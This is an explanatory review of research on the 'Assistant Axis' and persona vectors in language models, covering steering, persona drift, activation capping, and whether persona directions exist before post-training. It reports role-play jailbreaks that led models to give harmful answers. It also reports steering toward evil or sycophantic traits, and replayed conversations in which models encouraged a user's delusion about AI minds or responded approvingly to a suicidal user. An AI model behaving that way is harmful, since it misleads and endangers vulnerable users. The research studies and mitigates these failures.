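To test whether the axis affects behaviour, the team steered models along it at a middle layer and at every token. They chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as researcher, debugger and lawyer, because models often take on these roles while still calling themselves an AI. They asked questions such as "Who are you?" and "Where did you come from?", and a judge model classified the identity expressed in each answer.

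Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to abandon the AI identity. Qwen was the most likely to claim to be human. When the team told it to be a debugger and asked its name, the unsteered model answered as Qwen, while the steered model answered as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Gemma more often adopted nonhuman identities, and Llama adopted human and nonhuman ones about equally often.

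Stronger steering pushed Llama and Gemma into theatrical, mystical prose. Llama, in the role of a planner, described pausing to gaze into the whispers of the cosmos, then gave its name as Ka'zion. Qwen sometimes wrote like this too. Lu and colleagues suggest that this behaviour corresponds to the average persona at the far end of the axis, where bards and ghosts are common. They compared the axis with the first principal component but not with random vectors, so the style might instead result from a general disturbance of the model. That is less likely, though, because two different models ended up with much the same style.

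Steering towards the Assistant had the opposite effect. The team tested this with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Each one told the model to play a character likely to comply with harmful requests, then asked a question in one of 44 categories of harm. On 1,100 such combinations, the unsteered models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without the role. Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced the share of harmful answers, and steering away raised it slightly.

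The improvement came more often from harmless answers that stayed on the subject than from refusals, which increased only slightly and only in some models. For example, when Qwen played a tax-evading business owner and was asked how to cut overheads, it suggested outsourcing and better contracts with suppliers. Some of the other published answers are safe mainly because they are vague.

The axis also has an effect in base models, where steering along it favours helpful human characters such as consultants.

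### The axis and the refusal direction

If steering towards the Assistant had mostly produced refusals, the axis might have been another version of the refusal direction. Researchers usually find that direction by subtracting a chat model's mean activation on harmless prompts from its mean activation on harmful ones. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that removing this direction from the activations changes whether a model refuses, though later studies dispute that refusal depends on a single direction.

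Zhong and Li measured the angle between the refusal direction and the Assistant Axis in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They computed the refusal direction from the activations at the last token of 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts. To compute the Assistant Axis, they took the average activation for default answers and subtracted the average for answers given in character, across 88 traits.

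At layer 20, the cosine similarity was −0.118 in Llama and −0.060 in Qwen, or angles of about 97 and 93 degrees. A random vector's similarity to the same directions reached 0.042 in absolute value, so Qwen's figure is only slightly beyond what chance produced. In Llama, the similarity stayed between −0.06 and −0.14 from layer 8 onwards. In Qwen, it changed sign several times but stayed between −0.09 and 0.09.

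The two directions are therefore nearly perpendicular, and the slight overlap in Llama has the opposite sign from the one expected if being the Assistant meant refusing. This agrees with the steering results, in which models mostly redirected harmful requests instead of refusing them. However, the comparison used smaller models than those of Lu and colleagues, and an axis computed from traits instead of roles. Perpendicular directions can also influence the same behaviour, because both feed into later layers.

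### Persona drift

Persona drift is a model's gradual departure from its usual character during a conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes earlier work by Li and colleagues, who saw significant drift in LLaMA-2-70B within eight rounds of conversation with itself. A system prompt assigned the personas in that work, and Li's team attributed the drift to the model paying less and less attention to the prompt. This explanation cannot account for drift in a model without a system prompt, which is the case Lu and colleagues tested.

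The researchers simulated conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. For each subject they wrote five user profiles, such as a graduate student struggling with perfectionism, and a model generated 20 topics per profile. A model then played the user in 100 conversations per subject, each up to 15 turns long. To make sure the results did not depend on one simulated user, the researchers ran everything three times, with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as the user.

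After each turn, the researchers projected the model's average activation onto the Assistant Axis. In coding and writing conversations, the projection mostly stayed within the Assistant's usual range, although Gemma drifted somewhat in writing, probably because some users asked for a particular creative voice. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, all three models moved well away from the Assistant, whichever model played the user. Llama drifted furthest when the subject was AI and subjective experience.

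The team then examined which user messages led to low projections. They converted each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and used linear regression to predict the projection of the model's next answer onto the axis. The embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the projection, but only 10% of the variation in how much it had changed since the previous answer.

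The model stayed close to the Assistant when users requested a bounded task or editing, or asked technical or practical how-to questions. It moved away when users pressed it to reflect on its own workings, demanded to know what its experience was like, asked it to write in a specific voice or disclosed emotional distress.

Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position on the axis depends mostly on the latest message, not on its previous position. If so, "drift" is a slightly misleading word, because the model mostly follows the user and has little tendency to keep moving on its own. In one supporting example, a user told Qwen to play a broker in illegal financial information, and its projection onto the axis fell at once. After a series of ordinary how-to questions, the projection returned to the Assistant's range. Qwen had complied with the earlier harmful requests, but it refused the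 next one about half the time.

The regression is weaker evidence than the example. It pooled all four subjects, so part of the 53% to 77% may come from distinguishing coding questions from personal confessions. Consecutive messages in a conversation also tend to be similar, and a message very similar to the previous one would predict little change whether or not the model's history matters. A more direct test would have included the model's previous position as a second predictor.

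*Many Are My Names*, the sparse autoencoder study of role-play, found something similar in single latents. In two smaller models, some latents distinguish the detached Assistant from a model immersed in a role or story, a state the study calls Immersive Simulation Mode. Strong emotion from the user sometimes activated these latents even when nobody had asked for role-play, and the Assistant then became oddly theatrical. Gemma-3-4B entered the state immediately, while Llama-3.1-8B moved into it over several turns. In the study's interpretation, this state correlates with drift along the Assistant Axis.

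It also found latents that restore the Assistant persona. Steering with four latents in an early layer of Gemma made the Assistant interrupt a role or story to comment on how it would perform the role or write the story. Three of the four had this effect even after the character had replied, but only when the steering covered at least part of a later user turn. This suggests that processing a user's request is part of what restores the Assistant, which would help explain why how-to questions restored Qwen's default character.

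A persona that stays stable in short coding conversations may still drift in longer ones. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for persona drift in long agentic coding sessions, where a model uses tools to work on software, reports such drift. It measures drift from the text alone, using questions scored by a judge model and automatic checks, such as whether the model still follows a simple formatting rule. This result does not contradict that of Lu and colleagues, because a model can break a formatting rule without taking on another character, and because their coding conversations stopped at 15 turns.

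### Angel and demon

Lu and colleagues tested whether distance from the Assistant makes harmful answers more likely. They combined the 275 role prompts with ten harmless questions to produce 2,750 opening turns, and recorded where each turn lay on the Assistant Axis. They then followed each one with each of 440 harmful questions and measured how often the model gave a harmful answer.

Harmful answers were more common when the opening turn was further from the Assistant end of the axis, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Position on the axis therefore accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in the rate of harmful answers. Opening turns near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers, while the rate for those far from it ranged from very low to high.

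The angel and demon roles show why the correlation is not higher. They lie at a similar distance from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. Suppose activations had only two dimensions and the axis ran along the first, with the Assistant at (10, 0), the angel at (2, 5) and the demon at (2, −5). Both characters would project to 2, because they differ only in the second dimension, which the projection discards.

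The axis therefore measures how far a model is from the Assistant, but not which character it has become or whether that character is good or bad. If it were used to detect harmful behaviour, it would also flag a harmless bedtime story. Distinguishing an angel persona from a demon persona would require another direction, such as a persona vector for malice. Lu and colleagues conclude only that moving away from the Assistant makes it possible for a model to take on harmful traits.

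### Activation capping

Since harm was rare near the Assistant, one could try steering a model towards it all the time. Anthropic, the AI company where several of the researchers work, warns that constant steering risks damaging the model's abilities. The team instead developed activation capping, which intervenes only when the projection falls below a threshold:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

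Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection and τ is the threshold. If v is (1, 0), τ is 3 and h is (1, 2), the projection is 1, so the formula adds 2 along v to reach the threshold and gives (3, 2). An activation of (5, 2) does not change because its projection is already above the threshold. Despite its name, the cap sets a minimum projection. Ordinary steering would have added the same amount to both activations.

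Lu and colleagues set the floor, τ, at the 25th percentile of the projections of 912,000 answers that the models gave as the Assistant or as other characters. They report that the average default answer also lies at about this value. This is surprisingly low for a character at the extreme end of the first component, and they do not explain why. Because the floor is near the Assistant's average rather than at the bottom of its normal range, applying it probably changes many ordinary answers as well.

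Capping a single layer was not enough. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. These settings reduced harmful answers to the role-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%. The models did about as well as before, and sometimes slightly better, on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Capping along the first principal component reduced harmful answers less. The team did not report capping results for Gemma.

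Even after a 60% reduction, between a quarter and a third of the jailbreaks would still succeed, given how often they worked before. The true effect may also be somewhat smaller, because the team chose the best settings using the same tests it reports results on.

They also replayed several conversations that had gone badly, using the same user messages but with the cap in place. In one, a simulated user came to believe they were discovering a new kind of mind in Qwen, and mentioned that their family was worried. The uncapped model told them, "You're touching the edges of something real". The capped model was more cautious about AI consciousness and did not encourage the belief. In another, Llama failed to recognise that a distressed user was talking about suicide and responded approvingly. The capped model identified the distress and suggested contact with other people. The replays show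 better individual responses but not how such conversations would end, because a real user would have reacted to the new answers.

None of the models was a frontier model, and Qwen ran with its reasoning mode off. The benchmarks also leave out role-play and fiction, where users want the model to leave its default character and capping is most likely to interfere. A floor on this axis would pull the angel persona back towards the Assistant about as strongly as it would pull the demon persona.

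## Persona directions before post-training

Finding a persona vector or the Assistant Axis in a chat model doesn't show whether pretraining produced the direction or post-training added it. Researchers have used three tests to find out, and each supports a different conclusion.

| Test | Procedure | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shared geometry | Compute the directions in both models and compare them | The base model separates the same characters or traits in a similar way |
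| Chat-to-base steering | Add a chat model's direction to the base model | The base model's later layers turn the direction into recognisable behaviour |
| Base-to-chat steering | Add a base model's direction to the chat model | The direction existed before post-training and still affects behaviour after it |

All three tests rely on a chat model starting as a copy of its base model. Two networks trained separately from scratch arrange their activations differently, so comparing a direction in one with a direction in the other would be meaningless. Post-training adjusts an existing network, which keeps the two models' axes roughly aligned. Some similarity between the models is therefore expected by default.

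### Reading the same text

Lu and colleagues tested whether the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 27B, both of which are public, represent personas along similar directions. They ran the base model over answers the chat model had written in character, recorded the activations and repeated the principal component analysis. The top three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat model. The default Assistant again lay at one end of the first component, with bards and bohemians at the other. Lu and colleagues conclude that base models probably already contain these axes and that the axes come from the pretraining text.

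They also found that each role's vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the two models. Some of this similarity is expected, because a role vector is a plain average and includes everything that all the answers have in common. Activations for quite different texts can be almost as similar. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, found that activations in a base Gemma model had an average similarity of 0.977 between texts conveying the same emotion and 0.962 between texts conveying different emotions. The principal components are more informative, because the analysis subtracts the overall average first.

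The main weakness of the test is that the chat model wrote the text. A bard's answers are full of metaphor, while a consultant's are orderly and use business vocabulary. Any good language model should represent those differences when it reads the answers, whether or not it uses the same directions to play a character. The result shows that Gemma's base model can tell the characters' texts apart, but not that it moves along these axes when it writes. One check would be to run the same answers through an unrelated model. If its first component ranked the roles in the same order, the ranking might mostly reflect the texts. Another check would be to have the base model write the text itself.

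Keeman's main experiment also concerns reading. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short scenes that each convey one of eight emotions without naming it. One scene about grief describes a table set for two, with one plate untouched and an urn across from it. Keeman ran the scenes through the base and chat versions of three models and trained probes on each model's activations to identify the emotion. Each score below is the probability that a probe ranks a random scene with a given emotion above a random scene without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

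| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.954 | 0.933 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.988 | 0.981 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.989 | 0.987 |

Emotion is about as easy to read from the base models as from the chat models. Probes that only had to separate emotional scenes from neutral ones scored at least 0.999 in all six models. They gave 24 vivid but neutral passages an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the emotional scenes, so they weren't simply detecting vivid writing. Post-training therefore did not create these models' ability to recognise emotion.

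Post-training may have changed how the models organise emotions. In the base version of Llama-3-8B, activations clustered more by whether a text used emotion words than by which emotion it conveyed, while in the chat version they clustered more by emotion. Keeman suggests that instruction tuning reorganises what pretraining has already encoded, but only one of the three model pairs supports this. Gemma showed the opposite pattern, and both versions of the smallest Llama model clustered by the presence of emotion words. Keeman treats this part of the analysis as exploratory. A single author also wrote the scenes, and no independent panel checked which emotions they conveyed.

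Equal probe scores also don't show that the two versions use the same directions, because each model had its own probe. Recognising grief in a scene is different from writing as a grieving character, so although the experiment supports the idea that pretraining supplies the raw material for personas, it doesn't test personas themselves.

### Steering a base model with a chat model's direction

In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues computed the Assistant Axis in the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, then used it to steer the base versions as they generated text. Because base models don't reliably answer questions, the team gave them openings to continue, such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". They collected 400 completions of each opening at each steering strength, then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to summarise the completions and sort them into categories.

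Steering towards the Assistant made both models more likely to describe supportive or professional work, such as that of a therapist or consultant, and much less likely to describe religious or spiritual purposes. Speakers in both models more often described themselves with words such as friendly, kind and helpful. Gemma's speakers also became less extraverted, anxious and stubborn, while Llama's became less creative and curious.

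Lu and colleagues interpret this to mean that the axis mainly comes from helpful, harmless human characters that the base model already represents. Post-training would then have kept the direction but added other associations, including being an AI. Steering along it favours a human therapist in the base model but an AI assistant in the chat model.

A simpler explanation is that the axis partly represents a style of writing. Bards and prophets are at the far end, so steering away from it should favour plain, professional prose over mystical prose. When a sentence begins "My job is to", that change of style alone could lead the model to describe more consultants and fewer priests. Testing openings that don't prompt for a job or a personality would help separate style from character.

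Steering a base model with a direction from a chat model also cannot show that the base model had formed that direction itself. For example, Du and colleagues found that a chat model's refusal direction works in the base model, but the base model's own refusal direction has only a limited effect in the chat model.

A refusal direction extracted from a base model may track harmful subject matter rather than refusal, since base models seldom refuse. They can still write refusals when steered to, because pretraining text contains many examples of people declining requests. Steering a base model with a chat model's refusal direction can therefore work even when the usual extraction method finds no equivalent direction in the base model. To show that a usable direction existed before post-training, researchers need to extract it from the base model.

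### Four traits during pretraining

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues extracted persona vectors from 17 public checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, which are copies of the open model saved during pretraining. The checkpoints range from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens into training, with most near the beginning. The team studied four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous.

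The usual extraction method uses a system prompt to tell a chat model how to behave, but base models don't reliably follow such instructions. The team instead described a fictional character called Alex. For evil, one pair of opposing descriptions had Alex wanting to cause suffering or having a strong ethical compass. The model then continued a sentence such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". Each trait had five pairs of descriptions and 20 situations. The team discarded continuations that were incoherent or didn't express the intended character, then computed the vectors as usual.

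To steer different checkpoints by comparable amounts, the team used

h ← h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖,

where μ is the average length of an activation at that layer of the model being steered. If c is 0.5 and the average length is 40, the added vector has length 20. Without this adjustment, the same vector could be a large push at one checkpoint and a small one at another, because activation lengths changed a great deal during pretraining. The team used c = 0.5 for three of the traits and 0.3 for humour.

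The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. At earlier checkpoints, the model's text was too incoherent or didn't express the traits clearly enough. The directions may have formed earlier, since the method can only find them once the model can write about Alex.

At the checkpoint after 21 billion tokens, the unsteered model continued a sentence about how Alex would deal with business competitors by writing that he would produce many things that nobody else could. With the evil vector added, it wrote that the only way to get rid of the competitors was to kill them. Humour developed much more slowly and was still hard to steer at the end of pretraining. The team suggests that this is because malice is common and simple in online text, while humour requires language skills that the model was still learning.

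The team also tested random vectors and vectors computed after shuffling the labels on the continuations. The shuffled vectors are a particularly useful control because they come from the same texts and differ only in which texts are labeled as expressing the trait. Both controls had little effect on the traits, while the real vectors had effects three to ten times as large. This is good evidence that the directions carry information about the traits rather than just disturbing the model.

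The directions kept changing after they first appeared. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vectors for the same traits at the end of pretraining. This similarity rose steadily, with the largest changes early on. Continuations about harming people for pleasure also became more common early in the evil vector's development.

A cosine similarity of 0.3 is far above chance, but the two vectors are still about 73 degrees apart. Suppose the final vector is (1, 0) and the early one is (0.3, 0.95). Adding ten times the early vector moves an activation by 3 along the final direction and by 9.5 at right angles to it. If the early vector steers the finished model, the effect may come only from the small part it shares with the final vector, or the rest may also affect the trait. Steering with each part separately would show which is true.

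### Steering the chat model with a base model's direction

The team next steered OLMo-3's chat versions with the vectors from pretraining. OLMo-3's developers had released the model after each main stage of post-training, so the researchers could test it after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

Vectors from early in pretraining still steered the final chat model, and those from later checkpoints generally had larger effects. The strength of steering also changed between the stages of post-training:

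- After supervised fine-tuning, steering had a smaller effect on impoliteness but a larger effect on evil, sycophancy and humour.
- After DPO, the effects on evil and sycophancy fell.
- Reinforcement learning reduced the effects only slightly further.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* attributes the fall in impoliteness to the polite examples used for supervised fine-tuning. It concludes that most of the suppression happens during DPO, when training first uses preferences against harmful responses.

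The increase after supervised fine-tuning is harder to explain. The team suggests that traits are easier to extract from instruction-tuned models, but the vectors in this experiment came from the base model and were the same at every stage. Another possible cause is the change in prompts, since the base model continued sentences about Alex while the chat models answered in their normal chat format. Comparisons among the three chat versions don't have this problem, so the fall after DPO is better evidence of a change in the model.

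What changed during DPO is less clear. The chat model may respond less to the direction, or it may begin to respond and then correct itself, as Zeng and colleagues saw when they added a malice vector to gpt-oss-20b. Its own direction for the trait may also have rotated away from the base model's. Any of these changes would reduce the effect of steering, but only the first resembles a reduction in the trait's strength.

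### A replication and an exception

The team repeated the study with Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data and a different recipe. Persona vectors already worked at its earliest public checkpoint, which comes after 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of pretraining. This shows that the result isn't specific to OLMo-3, but Apertus has no public checkpoint early enough to confirm the 0.22% figure.

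Post-training generally suppressed the traits less in Apertus than in OLMo-3, except for evil. Vectors for evil taken before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion pretraining tokens had almost no effect on the chat model, while early vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy mostly remained effective.

This exception covers most of pretraining and involves the trait most clearly relevant to safety. A safety team could not assume that an evil vector found partway through pretraining would still work in the finished chat model. The failure may partly reflect weak steering, since the researchers used a coefficient of 0.3 for evil, compared with 0.5 for sycophancy and 0.7 for impoliteness, but this cannot fully explain it because later evil vectors worked better. The vectors in Apertus also changed less over pretraining than those in OLMo-3, so a stable direction does not guarantee successful transfer.

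The chat model may still have a suitable direction even if a transfer fails. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compared extracted vectors with an adapter, a small add-on trained to shift a model's activations to produce a chosen behaviour. On average across 18 models, the best extracted vectors scored 0.20 for expressing traits and the adapter scored 0.45, where 0 is the original model's level. Extracted vectors nearly matched the adapter at making a model use bullet points (0.88 against 0.89). They did no better than the original model at making it speak like a pirate or a grumpy critic, although the adapter worked to some extent.

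This comparison gave the extracted vectors an advantage, because the researchers chose the best of six for each run using the same instructions they used to report the scores. The gap suggests that subtracting averages can miss a shift the model can respond to. Changing the task can also weaken a vector, even within one model, as *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* found with summaries and emails. When an Apertus vector fails in the chat model, possible reasons include the extraction method, the prompt format and post-training.

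### Does the chat model use the direction in the same way?

If a direction from the base model successfully steers the chat model, that shows the direction can still produce the trait, but the chat model may normally produce the trait in another way. Post-training could build a new mechanism for the same behaviour and leave the old one intact. Steering would then activate the old mechanism even if the chat model no longer used it.

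Different directions can produce the same trait. The OLMo-3 team also extracted evil vectors from short dialogues involving Alex and from stories. The vectors from descriptions, dialogues and stories had cosine similarities below 0.5 with one another, yet each increased malicious content in the other formats as well. The table shows the average increase in the final version of the base model, on a scale from 0 to 100.

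| Source of the vector | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogues | Tested on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| Dialogues | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| Stories | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |

The increase of 3.7 for dialogue vectors on stories was not statistically significant, but the other increases were. The kind of malice also differed, with description vectors producing more attacks on people who had challenged Alex and dialogue vectors producing more harm in the name of an ideal. The base model therefore has no single "evil direction" for the chat model to inherit. A chat model might rely mainly on one of these directions, on a mixture of them, or on something else that also responds to steering.

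The size of the added vector also matters. A vector half as long as the average activation may move the model's activations well outside the range they reach without steering. The resulting behaviour shows how later layers respond to such activations, but not whether they occur in ordinary use.

Two further experiments would test this more directly. Researchers could have the chat model write sycophantic answers without steering and check whether its activations move along the base model's sycophancy vector. They could also remove that direction from the chat model while prompting it to be sycophantic. If this made sycophantic answers less common, and removing random directions did not, the chat model would depend on the inherited direction. If sycophancy persisted, the model would have another way to produce it. Du and colleagues have already found evidence of the first kind for truth. A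 probe they trained on a base model worked about as well on the chat model's activations.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* summarises its results as "Pretraining sets the persona; post-training only tunes its volume". The first half is well supported for the traits the paper studied, since usable directions existed long before post-training began. The second half goes further than the evidence, because it would be true only if the chat model used the same directions in the same circumstances, and steering alone cannot establish that.

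The study also argues that the Assistant is more like a particular combination of traits from pretraining than a new representation. But evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour are a weak test of this claim, because developers try to keep the first three out of the Assistant and humour is at most a minor part of it. A stronger test would trace traits such as patience and conscientiousness through pretraining, along with the tendency to speak as an AI, which Lu and colleagues think the axis acquired later.

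## Whether the Assistant is one character among many

Even if all of the Assistant's traits came from pretraining, post-training could still give the Assistant a status that no other character has. Researchers describe what a chat model does with its default character in two ways.

According to the persona selection model, the Assistant is one character among many and only the language model's default role. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the language model to an author and the Assistant to a character in a story. The Assistant may lie at one end of the Assistant Axis, but it is still a point in persona space like any other.

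In the reference-point picture, the Assistant also affects how the model handles other characters and other people's text. G. and Lindsey (2026) point out in *From Simulation to Enaction* that post-training usually trains only the Assistant's turns, so the model treats one speaker differently from the others. They suggest that the model may move from simulating the Assistant to "enacting" it, which means treating its outputs as actions that will shape its later inputs.

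The two pictures make different predictions:

| Situation | One character among many | Reference point |
|---|---|---|
| Reading its own text | The model treats text it wrote as the Assistant like text it wrote in any other role | Text it wrote as the Assistant stands out |
| Judging authorship in another role | No character is a standard for all the others | The model compares the text with what the Assistant would write |
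| Predicting what a user will say | The Assistant's preferences have no effect | The Assistant's preferences affect the prediction |
| Playing another role | The new character replaces the Assistant | Part of the Assistant remains |

### Recognising its own text

G. and Lindsey measured recognition through entropy, a model's uncertainty about the next token:

H = −Σ p_v log p_v,

where p_v is the probability of token v. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and about 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 on its own chat answers and 1.74 on web text, which is like choosing among six equally likely tokens. But these texts differ in format and subject as well as in who wrote them.

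For a fairer comparison, five chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and each model then read all the answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The advantage was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and was 0.1 to 0.4 in models with about 70 billion.

The base version of Llama showed no such advantage, but it was reading the chat model's answers, not its own. OLMo-3 32B provides a better test because each checkpoint read text it had generated. The base model had essentially no advantage on its own text. After supervised fine-tuning, an advantage appeared only when the text was in the assistant's turn. After DPO, it also appeared in the user's turn and without any chat formatting. Reinforcement learning then increased the advantage. This test may still put the base model at a disadvantage, because its text is probably more erratic than the chat models'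 answers.

Part of the mechanism seems to come from pretraining. G. and Lindsey added single tokens to a text and measured how the model's entropy changed. They found that

ΔH/H ≈ a · (S − H)/H + β,

where H is the entropy before the token, ΔH is the change, and S is the token's surprise, or −log of the probability the model gave it. The value of a was similar in the base and chat models, so both become more confident after unsurprising tokens. The value of β was near zero for both models on web text but strongly negative for the chat model in a chat. If β is −0.5, for example, a token exactly as surprising as expected halves the entropy. Steering along directions that represent surprise also raised and lowered entropy, which shows that these representations affect the model's confidence.

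The models also recognised their own text in other roles. When G. and Lindsey told all five to be pirates, or all five to be scientists, each model still had its lowest entropy on its own answers. In a test of eight personas within Llama, entropy was lower when the model read a text in the same role it had used to write it. It was lowest when that role was the default Assistant, so the Assistant's advantage here is a matter of degree.

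Llama can also report when someone else has written the start of its answer. When asked to think of a food, it seems to choose one before it writes anything. When researchers started its answer with "Haggis is", it usually reported the interference. After they replaced its stored activations for the user's question with those for a question about haggis, the probability of a report fell below 0.01 in four of the five topics tested and to 0.16 in the other. The opposite change could make the model report interference in an answer it had written itself. It therefore seems to compare the answer with a stored intention. This comparison didn't depend on the entropy and surprise directions, so it appears to be a separate mechanism.

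### Who wrote this?

In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles in each of 22 roles, including a librarian, a dragon and Shakespeare. The model then read the summaries in each of those roles and as the default Assistant. Each time, G. asked whether it had written them and recorded the probability of the answer "Me".

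As the Assistant, the model gave "Me" a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and near zero for human ones. It was similarly confident that it had written the base model's summaries, so "Me" may mean something closer to "I could have written this". Low entropy alone cannot explain the answers, because the Assistant denied writing famous texts that the model predicts very easily.

G. then averaged the activations for each role at layer 5 of 80 and measured how far each average was from the Assistant's. The further a role was from the Assistant, the less likely the Assistant was to claim that role's summaries as its own, with a correlation of −0.88 (another passage gives −0.83). In a smaller set of ten roles, the Assistant gave "Me" a probability of 0.89 for the librarian's summaries and 0.05 for the pirate's. This result fits both pictures, since any character might deny writing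 text by someone very different.

The same rule worked poorly when the model judged the summaries while playing other roles, where the distance between reader and writer had an average correlation of only −0.26 with authorship claims. Some pairs were also very lopsided. The pirate claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, while the dragon claimed the pirate's with a probability of 0.30.

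G. compared two ways to predict these judgements:

- **Reader against writer:** H_reader(text) − H_writer(text)
- **Assistant against reader:** H_Assistant(text) − H_reader(text)

Each H is the model's average entropy when it reads the text in that role. Comparing the reader's H with the writer's worked well for roles near the Assistant, such as the professor and librarian, but failed for distinctive roles such as the pirate and dragon. In those distinctive roles, the model tended to claim a text when it was easier to predict in that role than as the Assistant.

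Suppose a summary by the dragon has an entropy of 1.0 for the dragon, 1.4 for the pirate and 2.2 for the Assistant. The pirate's entropy is higher than the dragon's, which suggests that the pirate didn't write the summary, but lower than the Assistant's, which suggests that it did. In the experiment, the pirate nearly always claimed the dragon's work as its own.

G. tried each of the 22 other roles in the Assistant's place to test whether another could serve as the reference. The Assistant was among the best three of the 23 references for seven of the eight most distinctive readers, and no substitute was as consistently useful. For readers similar to the Assistant, the Assistant ranked 15th to 22nd. This results partly from the formula, because the two entropies nearly cancel when the reader resembles the Assistant. The base model was also a poor reference for those readers, ranking 11th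 to 19th.

These rankings don't show how much better the Assistant was than the alternatives. G. used the overall pattern to predict the judgements of readers left out of the analysis, and the predictions had a moderate correlation of 0.47 with those readers' actual judgements. The evidence also comes from one model and very short texts.

### The user's coin flip

In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) tested whether the Assistant's preferences affect predictions about someone else. The method comes from Marks and colleagues, who used it on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A user describes a harmless task and a harmful one, then says that a coin flip will decide which to request. The message stops just before the result, and the researcher reads the model's probabilities for heads and tails. A neutral predictor should give each side about 50%.

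Nguyen paired ten harmless tasks with ten harmful ones and ran each pair in four versions, changing the order of the tasks and which side of the coin went with each. This cancels out any general preference for heads or for the task described first. The table shows Nguyen's scores converted to the average probability of the harmless result.

| Chat model | Probability of the harmless result |
|---|---|
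| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 79% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79% |

Base models stayed near 50%, apart from a mild bias in the largest Qwen model. Nguyen reports that the bias in chat models grows with size within each family, except that Gemma 3 4B had a slight bias towards the harmful result. In the table, Qwen's 14B model also has a larger bias than its 32B model.

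Nguyen doubts that post-training simply taught the models that users prefer harmless tasks, because training normally doesn't reward predictions of the user's words, and safety data contain many harmful requests. Narrow fine-tuning provides stronger evidence. Nguyen tested models that other researchers had trained to give harmful advice in response to benign requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, training on dangerous sports advice and risky financial advice lowered the probability of the harmless result to about 43% and 42%, respectively. Such training also weakened the bias in two larger Qwen models, but didn't reverse it. Changing how the Assistant behaves therefore changed what the model predicted the user would say.

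The size of the bias also reflects the Assistant's own preferences. Nguyen asked six chat models directly which task in each pair they would rather do. The more strongly a model preferred the harmless task, the larger its coin-flip bias tended to be, with a correlation of 0.46 across all models and pairs.

In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, the bias appeared at the DPO stage, which is also when self-recognition spread beyond the assistant's turn in OLMo-3. It didn't appear at any stage in the reasoning version, whose preference data compared strong and weak reasoning rather than chat answers. This suggests that the content of the preference data matters more than the DPO method.

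Nguyen offers two explanations but cannot tell which is right. The Assistant may still be a character, but one that also influences the model's predictions about other speakers. Alternatively, post-training may have changed the underlying predictor, so the preference no longer belongs only to a character.

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Dumas suggests that the Assistant may have some power over the simulator that runs it. He compares this to stories written by base models in which a character changes the plot by writing in a magic book. But the magic book works because the character's words become part of the text that the model continues. The Assistant hasn't written anything in the coin-flip prompt, so any influence it has there must come from the model's weights.

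### What remains of the Assistant in other roles

*Many Are My Names* found that role-play personas keep a core of the Assistant's latents, and also tested whether story characters keep it. The study compared Gemma-3-4B in three settings: as the default Assistant, in four assigned roles (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and as the writer of a story. It selected latents that distinguished between these settings and had consistent effects when used for steering. It counted a latent as present in a setting if its average activation there was at least half its highest average in any setting.

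| Layer | Latents shared by the Assistant and role-play | Latents shared by the Assistant and stories |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 30 | 1 |
| 17 | 44 | 7 |
| 22 | 24 | 4 |

Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern, with 27 to 45 latents shared with role-play at each layer and at most four shared with stories. *The Assistant in Disguise*, a summary of the study by its authors, reports that latents for the Assistant's traits and identity were active on average in 83% of Gemma's Assistant samples, 51% of its role-play samples and 2% of its story samples.

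The latents for immersion in a role or story showed a different pattern. In Llama, one was never active in the single-turn Assistant samples but was active in almost all samples of role-play and requested stories. Story characters therefore seem to have the immersion without the Assistant's traits.

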